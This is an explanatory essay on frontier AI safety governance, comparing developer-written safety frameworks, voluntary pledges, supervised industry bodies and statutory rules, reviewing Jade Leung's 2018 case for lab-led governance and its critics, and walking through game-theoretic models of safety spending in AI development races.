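# AI Safety Procedures: When Developers Should Set Their Own and When Law Must Specify Them

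## Who can set an AI safety procedure, and who can enforce it

An AI safety procedure is a set of steps a company follows to prevent an AI model it builds from doing serious harm. It specifies which dangers the company tests for, how it protects the model from theft, who decides on release, and what happens after a bad test result. Developers wrote most of the procedures now in use. From 2023 on, governments asked them for public promises, and a few legislatures have since turned parts of company practice into law. People in industry, government and universities disagree about how much further the law should go. It could let developers set their own procedures, hold them to a broad duty, or prescribe the steps.

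The argument concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) puts their number at a handful at any one time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and many use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The European Union sets the threshold for its heaviest duties at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The measure is crude because, as *From Principles to Rules* acknowledges, the amount of computation is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for the risk.

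In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager warned that a future model might design chemical weapons, exploit flaws in safety-critical software or evade human control. They added that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will emerge from a training run, so a developer has to test for them. In a dangerous-capability test, staff or outside experts give an unreleased model tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program, and judge how much it would help somebody with bad intentions. The industry calls this red-teaming when the testers play an attacker. A developer's safety framework is a written policy on which dangers it tests for, what it does when it finds them, and who decides. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

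Outsiders have a claim to be involved in a developer's safety procedures because of externalities, the harms or benefits that fall on people other than the developer and its customers. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer, and the damage could exceed what it can pay. A developer that weighs only its own likely losses will therefore tend to test less than the public would want.

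### Writing a procedure and punishing a breach

The terms "self-regulation" and "regulation" conflate two questions: who writes a safety procedure, and who can punish a company for breaking it. The answers often differ. A legislature can require a developer to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote, and the state can then punish violations. A government can also write a procedure and attach no penalty. President Trump did this in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for federal assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and a company that declines breaks no law. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), Mingyan Liu calls the order a textbook example of soft law, meaning norms that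 encourage good behaviour without legally requiring it.

Punishment also depends on someone discovering the violation. A developer that cuts a month of testing to a week does so in private, on a model that no outsider has used. Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat getting regulators information about what companies are doing as a separate problem from setting standards and securing compliance. Their remedies include disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection.

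In a third-party audit, people independent of the developer examine its models or its conduct and report what they find. They may test the model itself and try to get dangerous help from it, or they may check whether the company carried out the tests in its own framework. A company can pass the second kind of audit even if its tests are weak, as long as it carried them out faithfully. Auditors do not normally punish anyone, so their reports have force only if a regulator, a board or the public acts on them. An audit's value also depends heavily on how much access the developer gave and on who chose and paid the auditor. Even so, the alternative is for developers to judge themselves. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to draft the EU's code of practice for developers, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

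Enforcement can come before or after the harm. Schuett and colleagues count fines, liability to victims and removal of a system from the market among the measures that follow a breach. A government can also act earlier by requiring a licence, insurance or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The timing matters most where the damage could exceed what the developer can pay, since the threat of a fine does little to deter a company that the accident would bankrupt anyway.

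### One requirement under six arrangements

A requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release could take any of the forms below. The wordings are illustrative.

| Arrangement | How the requirement might read | Who writes the test procedure | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy | "Our safety team tests every new model for dangerous capabilities before launch." | The developer | The developer's own managers and board |
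| Pledge | "We promise to test our models, and to let outside experts test them, before release." | The developer, within wording it has agreed with a government | Nobody in law; customers, staff and the press can embarrass the company |
| Supervised industry body | "Members shall submit each frontier model 30 days before release, for testing under this body's protocol." | The industry body | The body, with a government regulator above it |
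| Management-based regulation | "A developer shall write and publish a plan for testing its models before release, and shall follow it." | The developer | A public authority, if the developer has no plan or departs from it |
| High-level duty with an inspecting regulator | "A developer shall take adequate steps before release to establish that a model is safe." | The developer, subject to the regulator's judgement | The regulator, if the steps fell short |
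| Detailed rule | "Before release a developer shall run the tests in the schedule, and shall not release a model that exceeds the limits set there." | The legislature or an agency | A regulator or court, for any departure from the schedule |

A private policy binds a company only as long as its managers want it to. They can shorten the tests it requires the week before a launch, and if they never published the policy, outsiders will have nothing to compare the company's conduct with.

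Developers can also make public pledges about safety procedures. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" (quoted in CNAS, 2023, from a Washington security think tank). The fuller text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), listed biological and cyber dangers among the subjects for testing and said that the companies would draw on independent experts. CNAS pointed to a clause that limited such promises to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a new model that only equalled its rivals was not covered. A promise to test a model also does not commit a company to holding it back if it does badly. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump said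 the companies would enforce the latest pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, by "policing each other".

A supervised industry body makes binding rules for its members under a government regulator. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry and polices it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A contributor to the legal publication Lawfare proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed his own version. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the leading developers would pay for the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would write the tests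 and decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would hand over their models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), participation would be voluntary at first, so the body could not force developers to submit their models, and a formal regime would follow once the tests had been shown to work.

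Management-based regulation, a high-level duty and a detailed rule all back safety testing with legal penalties, but they penalise different failures. Suppose a developer's safety plan covers only cyberattacks. The developer runs every test in the plan, releases the model, and then learns that it gives expert help with biological weapons. Management-based regulation requires a firm to write its own safety plan and follow it, so this developer has probably complied, unless the statute lists biological weapons among the dangers a plan must address. A high-level duty states the aim and leaves the method to the developer. Under such a duty, the regulator can find the testing inadequate because it did not cover biology, however carefully the staff carried it out. A detailed rule lists the required tests, so the developer broke the law if the list includes a biological test, but not if the drafters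 left it out.

Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat "management-based" and "principle-based" regulation as near-synonyms, and both do leave the method to the firm. The biological-weapons case is a reason to distinguish them. An official can establish that a developer departed from its plan by comparing the plan with another document or a test log. Whether the plan was good enough is a technical judgement, and a high-level duty cannot work without someone able to make it. Schuett and colleagues give the example "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which does not specify how many testers a developer should hire or how long to give them. If no competent inspector reviews the result, the developer's own reading of the duty prevails, and the arrangement becomes more like a private policy.

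Safety rules can be more or less detailed. The same chapter gives the example of a rule requiring developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before they release it. A careless company could claim to have complied after an afternoon's work. A stricter version would name the protocol to follow. Regulators in other fields have set much more detailed rules. For example, US biosafety requirements for laboratories cover where handwashing sinks should go.

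How much power the enforcer should have is a separate question. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency that could block a model's release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Such an agency could apply either a broad duty or a long list of required tests. It would act before the model was released to the public, whereas an authority that can only impose fines has to wait for a breach.

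### Statutes, agency rules and technical standards

A government that decides to write the procedure seldom writes all of it in one place. Schuett and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Legislation is law that a legislature passes, such as an Act of Congress or the EU's AI Act.
- Regulation, in the narrow sense, consists of rules that an executive agency or regulator issues, usually to fill in a statute. The EU's vocabulary is a trap here, since a "Regulation" of the European Union is legislation.
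- Technical standards are detailed specifications from a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They are voluntary unless a law gives them effect.

Each level is normally more specific than the one above it. A statute might require developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release. An agency rule could then list the capabilities and set a deadline for sending the results to the agency. A technical standard might fix how many attempts the model gets at each task, which software tools it may use and how the testers score its answers. A developer could obey both the statute and the rule and still learn very little about the model's capabilities if the scoring were poor.

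The level at which a procedure is specified also affects who writes it. Many interested parties, including companies, typically help write standards, so a statute that looks strict but relies on a technical standard can leave much of the writing to the industry. In the EU, a firm that follows a standard from an officially appointed body benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities presume it has complied with the corresponding law. Legislatures usually take longest to revise their texts, but standards bodies can also be slow when they need agreement among many parties.

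Company practice can shape statutes too. CSIS found that the US state bills that became law were modest ones that mirrored what developers already did, while the most demanding proposals failed. The legislatures of those states gave legal force to much of what the companies' own safety frameworks already contained.

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Congress was at an impasse in September. Federal policy rests on pledges and voluntary testing, while a few states, including California and New York, impose binding duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce the risks. A code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, gives the details.

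## The case for developers leading, and its critics

The American states that passed frontier AI laws mostly copied what developers were already doing. In 2018 Jade Leung, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford group she had helped to found, gave a talk called *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*. She argued that states are ill-equipped to lead while AI governance is still forming, that private AI labs are better placed to do so, and that labs can have selfish reasons to lead in a way that serves the public.

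### The argument of 2018

Leung accepted the usual case for the state. Governments have a political authority that companies lack, only they can pass laws, and it is their job to provide public goods that nobody else will pay for. But she doubted their ability to govern AI. The problems AI raises cross borders, and a state's powers mostly stop at them. Legislators write a statute for a technology as it stands, and the technology then changes, often abruptly. Governing AI also takes experts who can judge how it might develop, and Leung thought governments had too few. A government without that expertise tends to clamp down early out of fear, or to do too little too late.

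An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes a similar problem, the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge observed about half a century ago that a new technology is easiest to control early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify slowing it down. Once the harms are apparent, control is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible. That counts in favour of company procedures, because managers can change them quickly, although they can also weaken them just as quickly.

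According to Leung, labs have advantages that governments lack. Their staff see results as they come in, so they can anticipate where the technology is heading and design rules to suit it. Labs also already operate across many countries.

Leung argued that labs would use this position well, assuming only that companies care about profit. Badly designed regulation, such as the blanket bans and export controls she cited in American biotechnology, is expensive for them. A company can try to avoid such rules by doing in advance what a regulator would want, and if regulators want what is good for the public, the company will reduce its externalities. Customers and employees can also punish bad conduct by leaving, and in 2018 Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all facing protests over uses of their AI. Companies also need working markets and stable societies, so one that plans far enough ahead has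 reason to avoid a catastrophe.

The argument that companies will act to head off regulation is hard to reconcile with the claim that states are ill-equipped to regulate. A company has reason to head off regulation only if it expects some, and a government too slow and ignorant to write rules poses little threat. Leung could answer that ignorant governments are the most likely to ban things wholesale. But then the easiest way for a company to avoid a ban is to reassure officials, who cannot tell thorough testing from a good presentation. The argument from catastrophe is also incomplete, because a company that holds back gains little safety if its rivals continue.

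Leung did not think companies could manage alone. She said that they cannot pass laws, that monitoring compliance often requires outside groups, and that a company's incentives can diverge from the public interest in many ways. She wanted a regime that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable", in which companies would show what good governance looked like and others would follow.

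### What became of the precedents

Leung gave examples of companies that had already led in this way. One example was companies that make DNA to order. A malicious customer could order genetic material from a dangerous virus, so the companies began to screen orders. Leung said that they did this on their own initiative, and that screening became US policy a couple of years later.

The record partly supports her. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* confirms that the government had published no guidance specific to DNA synthesis companies when the industry acted. In November 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check both the sequences ordered and the customers. Their announcement, Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009),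 put their combined share of world capacity at about 80%.

The idea was not wholly the industry's, however, since Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* recounts that a government advisory board had recommended a screening system before the consortium existed. The US Department of Health and Human Services followed in October 2010 with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, which was voluntary. The consortium required companies to demonstrate that they could screen orders before joining, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that it required no retest afterwards. A member could therefore let its screening lapse without failing a test, and a customer whom every member turned away could still try companies outside the consortium. The industry produced a usable procedure early, as Leung's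 argument predicts, but neither the consortium's protocol nor the 2010 guidance gave anyone the power to punish a company that ignored it.

Leung's other main example was encryption. In the talk she credited IBM and the security company RSA with early research that brought strong encryption to market and largely became the American standard. A year later her doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), gave a much fuller history, in which the state was involved from the start. The National Bureau of Standards, a government agency, invited proposals for an encryption standard in 1975, and IBM submitted an algorithm. IBM cut the length of the key by more than half because the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, insisted on it. The key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a shorter one takes fewer guesses to find.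 The government adopted the weakened algorithm in 1977. About two decades later a civil liberties group cracked it by brute force, on a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build.

The standards agency, by then called NIST, first proposed RSA's algorithm as the federal standard for digital signatures because most of the market already used it. The NSA objected to the wide use of such a strong algorithm, and in 1991 NIST chose the NSA's design instead. More than 100 companies, trade associations and individuals sent comments, most of them critical, but NIST confirmed its choice in 1994. In 1993, during this dispute, the government also announced the Clipper chip, which would have let investigators decrypt private calls. The scheme was voluntary, and apart from 9,000 devices that the Justice Department had agreed to buy, fewer than 8,000 were sold.

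The history of civilian encryption doesn't fit the idea that companies lead and the state catches up, and it should also worry anyone who expects better-informed governments to settle the matter. The NSA employed some of the best cryptographers in the world and used their expertise to keep civilian encryption weak. Companies favored stronger security, but they had customers asking for it, such as banks that needed encryption to protect themselves. An AI developer's customers benefit much less from a test that stops a stranger from building a weapon, so the market gives the developer less reason to run it.

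### Who can put pressure on a developer

Other people might demand such tests if customers will not. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys what groups inside and outside a company can do where no dedicated body exists to bring them together.

Managers have the most direct control. They can write policies, set up reviews and appoint outside advisers. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, reviewing the social effects of each release before the next. Axon, which makes police equipment, followed its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition to the police. But managers can also dismiss their advisers. Google dissolved an external AI council soon after launching it, amid an outcry over who was on it.

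Employees have influence when their skills are scarce. In 2018 somebody, probably a Google employee, told the news site Gizmodo that the company was helping the US Department of Defense to classify drone footage under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and Google announced that it would leave the project and publish principles for future defence work. Cihon and colleagues found the same sequence of leak, press report and open letter in other episodes at Google. But when about 6,000 Amazon employees asked their company to stop using AI for oil extraction, management carried on.

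Investors can in principle replace a company's board, but at Facebook and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders held most of the votes. Amazon's shareholders voted on resolutions about its facial recognition service in 2019 and 2020. The securities regulator blocked the company's attempt to keep the resolutions off the ballot, but they failed. Competitors had more influence on the same issue. In 2020 IBM said that it would no longer sell facial recognition to the police, and Amazon and Microsoft soon followed. This happened during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so it is hard to tell how much each company was responding to its rivals or to the public mood.

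Besides writing new rules, governments can refuse to buy unsafe products, offer tax discounts for audited systems, or hold a company to its own promises. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to hold Facebook to its privacy policy. The company settled a case over breaches of that policy in 2011, but the violations continued. It settled again in 2019 for $5 billion, in a year when it made nearly $18.5 billion in profit. Cihon and colleagues remark that a company could treat such a fine as a cost of doing business.

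These cases support Leung's claim that employees and the public can sometimes influence a company. But most concern whom a company sells to or what it releases. Cihon and colleagues point out that the press and the public pay less attention to the earlier stages of development, and coverage of a risk tends to peak just after something has gone wrong. A developer that cuts short a test for dangerous capabilities would face little of this pressure unless an employee spoke up. The survey claims only that because governments are slow, everybody else has "a clear, even if interim, role".

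### Legitimacy and conflict of interest

After Leung's talk, an audience member objected that AI labs are not democratic institutions, so their sense of right and wrong may not match the public's. Leung replied that one could accept less democracy in return for faster and better-designed rules. She also thought it helped that only a handful of labs mattered much, because people could find out what their founders believed and lobby them. But she admitted that she did not know what the public could do if the labs chose badly.

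A commenter on the published transcript offered a stronger defence of companies. The commenter argued that a big shipping company has a rightful say in port standards because everyone who hired it has implicitly endorsed its expertise. That is a good reason to ask a company for advice but a weaker one to let it decide, since many of the people a dangerous AI model might harm never chose to be the developer's customers. The commenter also doubted that states have any special authority beyond what they earn by passing good laws. But voters can remove a government that passes bad laws, a power they don't have over a developer.

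The other main objection is that developers have a conflict of interest. Just Security's essay accepts much of what Leung said about where the expertise is. In 2014 universities released most machine-learning models, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. The essay draws the opposite lesson from Leung, that the companies best able to restrain AI least want to. It adds that large companies ask for regulation partly because they hope for friendly rules that raise their rivals' costs. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

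OpenAI had tried to deal with this conflict through its own structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it needed more money in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary, which had a legal duty to uphold the nonprofit's mission (Lawfare). In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Toner and McCauley (2024) later concluded, in *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*, that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", especially under the pressure of profit (quoted in TIME, 2024).

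OpenAI's new board rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events, and one company's crisis cannot settle the general question. The case is still informative because few companies have given a safety-minded board so much formal power. The failure was in enforcement, so their conclusion is compatible with letting developers write their own procedures, as long as someone outside the company can make them comply.

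IAI's *We need to democratize AI* draws a different lesson from the same crisis, arguing that four board members should not have had such power without accountability. It also expresses little confidence in "the sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" and instead proposes a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests.

Writers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, want the government to intervene. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* calls for enforceable safety standards for every company, because otherwise some will cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the September 2026 accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*,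 oppose both strict approval before every release and industry self-governance. They propose a federal law that gives a say to civil society and the people AI affects.

Self-regulation still has defenders, including City Journal, which considers it the best prospect for sensible measures. A paper from the Hoover Institution makes a more specific case against relying on national law. The knowledge needed to build AI is public and the computing power is for sale, so no country can decide alone which capabilities will exist. This limits what a mandate can do, but it limits a developer's own policy even more, because that policy doesn't bind any other company.

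Another commenter on the transcript objected that Leung judged government unfairly by taking regulation to mean rigid statutes, since a law can also state broad principles and leave the method to experts or to the companies. Laws of this kind need less rewriting when the technology changes, but they depend on competent inspectors, so Leung's doubt about government expertise matters even more for them.

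### How the premises have fared since 2018

That doubt is weaker than it was, at least for a few countries. Britain now has a government body, the AI Security Institute, that studies and tests advanced models. After GovAI, Leung led governance work at OpenAI and then became the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 the government announced the *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). A state can evidently hire people who have worked in the labs. But expertise does not guarantee access. In the United States, a developer can still decline the federal government's invitation to submit its models for assessment.

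Most governments have no such institute. Chatham House (2024) found that, with some exceptions, governments come to the table "too late or too poorly staffed to be seen as equals". *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, says that most states cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI and that many will import rules written elsewhere. It also says that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate or regulators can hire. Leung's premise about speed therefore looks at least as strong as it did in 2018.

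Leung limited her claim to the period when AI governance was taking shape, and that period may be over. Two or three years after the talk, a colleague from GovAI reviewed it in the comments. By then governments were paying far more attention, the European Union had proposed a comprehensive law, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy looked like. These changes weakened the claims that states were ill-equipped and labs better placed. The colleague still thought companies were probably the best authors of technical standards that later laws could draw on, but would not have asked them how to reform competition law. Companies did have reasons to serve the public, but the colleague was not sure that these outweighed their other motives. Leung's thesis also predicted that the state would take more control of AI and that researchers would lose political influence. If she was right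 about researchers, one of the pressures she counted on in 2018 is fading.

The leading developers are still trying to take the lead on safety. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release, an idea prompted by Hassabis's proposal. This is the kind of initiative Leung hoped for. It also suggests that the companies see a need for someone other than the developer to test the models.

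Under a California bill, SB 813, as The Dispatch describes it, private organisations licensed by the state's attorney general would set safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers that met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their systems. Specialists who keep up with the technology could then write the rules, while an elected official decided which specialists to trust. But if an organisation's standards were too lax, a developer could follow them, cause serious harm and still be shielded from its victims' claims.

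## Models of safety spending under competition

Leung expected the profit motive to make companies careful, at least if they plan far ahead. But a precaution takes time or money, and a developer that spends either may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem, which are useful for working out when a company's own interest is enough to keep it careful and when it needs outside pressure. The models can't be used to measure how dangerous AI is, because the researchers choose the numbers that go into them.

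### Why the usual incentives are weaker for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why companies in other industries make safe products. They pointed partly to the market, where customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous and accidents damage a company's reputation. Courts can also make a company compensate the people it injures, and regulators can fine it. If markets worked perfectly and everybody knew how much harm to expect, a company would spend about as much on safety as society wanted.

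Askell and colleagues thought each of these pressures was weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than they can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor way to learn when an accident can't be undone. Developers have trouble predicting failures too, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety while believing it spends enough.

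Liability is limited by what a developer can pay, and it works badly when harm is hard to trace to one company, as when people gradually lose trust in what they read online. Legal scholars disagree about whether liability and safety regulation work well together. Regulators may lack expertise, as Leung argued, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. If one system put its developer years ahead of everyone else, the developer might gain an overwhelming advantage before customers or courts could react.

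Competition makes the problem worse if being first brings an advantage. The first company to sell a new kind of system can win customers who later find switching a nuisance, and it can secure scarce chips, data and staff. Suppose one developer cuts its testing to get ahead. Its rivals are now less likely to be first, so they have a reason to cut their own testing. If they do, the developer that cut first may end up no further ahead than before, and all of them sell riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

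Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't usually skip trials to do it. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These pressures make it hard for competition to push safety below a minimum level.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI is this bad. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think this often outweighs the benefit of being first. Askell and colleagues accept that AI may have no first-mover advantage, and describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also assume, without believing it, that companies care only about profit.

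### What makes cooperation easier

A company "cooperates" in Askell and colleagues' analysis if it keeps up an acceptable level of precaution, though it can still compete on everything else. They identify five conditions that make this more attractive:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other will probably cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** both do well if both cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much.
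- **Low advantage:** a company that cuts corners alone doesn't gain much.
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both cut corners.

In a simple model, a company estimates how likely its rival is to be careful, then chooses between being careful and cutting corners according to which has the higher average payoff. Trust changes only the company's estimate of its rival. If cutting corners has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, a company will cut corners even if it trusts its rival completely, and preventing this requires changing the payoffs. A legal penalty does so by reducing what a company gains from cutting corners while its rival is careful.

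Companies that deal with each other repeatedly are more likely to cooperate, because each can punish the other later. Askell and colleagues also recommend joint safety research, correcting exaggerated ideas about how far companies' interests conflict, and opening more of the development process to outsiders. This openness would let companies check on each other, but in an earlier model openness could make a race more dangerous.

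### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

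A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Abandoning safety gains a team at most one point, which matters less when the maximum capability, μ, is high. If capabilities range up to 10, skill nearly always decides the race, and teams have little reason to reduce safety.

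Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong ones are more careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases.

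| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, while reducing enmity between them always makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share discoveries or merge. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, quoted by Askell and colleagues. It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and would help it instead.

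In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Publishing every team's capability is usually the most dangerous option, because teams have the strongest reason to cut corners when they know they are closely matched. The exception is the last row, where enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning. In that case, it's safer for everyone to know who is ahead than for each team to know only its own capability.

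The teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other, which weakens its apparent case against making developers disclose their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the firms can slow down out of self-interest. At levels in between, either outcome is stable, so the result depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

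This second model is closer to the position of real developers, who make decisions over years and watch each other closely. In it, secrecy makes a truce more tempting to break, because a firm that can hide a new system until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This finding supports disclosure rules, provided that firms learn about a rival's work early enough to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh had published a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two months earlier. In it, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. If the firms distrust each other enough, they race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a slowdown but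 that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### When safe teams lose the race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked which races need regulation. In their model, two teams compete for a large prize over many rounds. A team that ignores safety precautions works s times faster than a careful one, but with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything. Precautions cost a little, and each round brings in a little income, but these amounts hardly matter in a short race for a big prize.

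Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times faster but carries a 0.5 chance of disaster, and that the prize, divided by the number of rounds a careful team needs to finish, is 100. Two careful teams tie and get 50 each per round. Two unsafe teams also tie, but they finish sooner, so the prize is worth 150 per round, or 75 each. The chance of disaster halves their expected payoff to 37.5 each. When an unsafe team races a careful one, it has a 0.5 chance of winning 150 per round, for an average of 75, and the careful team gets nothing.

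| Chance of disaster (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 each | 60 each | 120 for the unsafe team, 0 for the safe one |
| 0.5 | 50 each | 37.5 each | 75 for the unsafe team, 0 for the safe one |
| 0.8 | 50 each | 15 each | 30 for the unsafe team, 0 for the safe one |

At p = 0.5, both teams would do better if both were careful than if both were unsafe. But each team does better by being unsafe, whether its rival is careful (75 against 50) or not (37.5 against 0).

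Safety is better for the two teams together when ½ is greater than (1 − p) × s/2, or equivalently when p is above 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.33.

Han and colleagues modelled whether teams choose safety, using a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. In a large population, safe work spreads if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team earns ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team earns (1 − p) × s against a safe rival and (1 − p) × s/2 against an unsafe one. Safe work therefore spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

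Between 0.33 and 0.78, the teams would prefer that everyone work safely, but unsafe work takes over. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and argue that regulation is needed only in this range. Above 0.78, the danger to the teams is enough to keep them careful. Below 0.33, they do better by taking the risk, so a rule against it would make them worse off.

Against a careful rival, an unsafe team does better than a safe one only if p is below 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer would rather be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. At p = 0.7, it needs to be at least 82% confident. A believable promise could be enough in this range, even without a penalty. Below 0.67 it couldn't, because one team's promise to be careful only makes cheating more profitable for the other.

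The dilemma zone gets bigger with more competitors. With five teams it runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies races in which some teams have many more connections than others. Han, one of the researchers, reports in a 2022 review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, that this variety reduces the conflict considerably. But that may not help much with frontier AI, where the few developers all watch each other.

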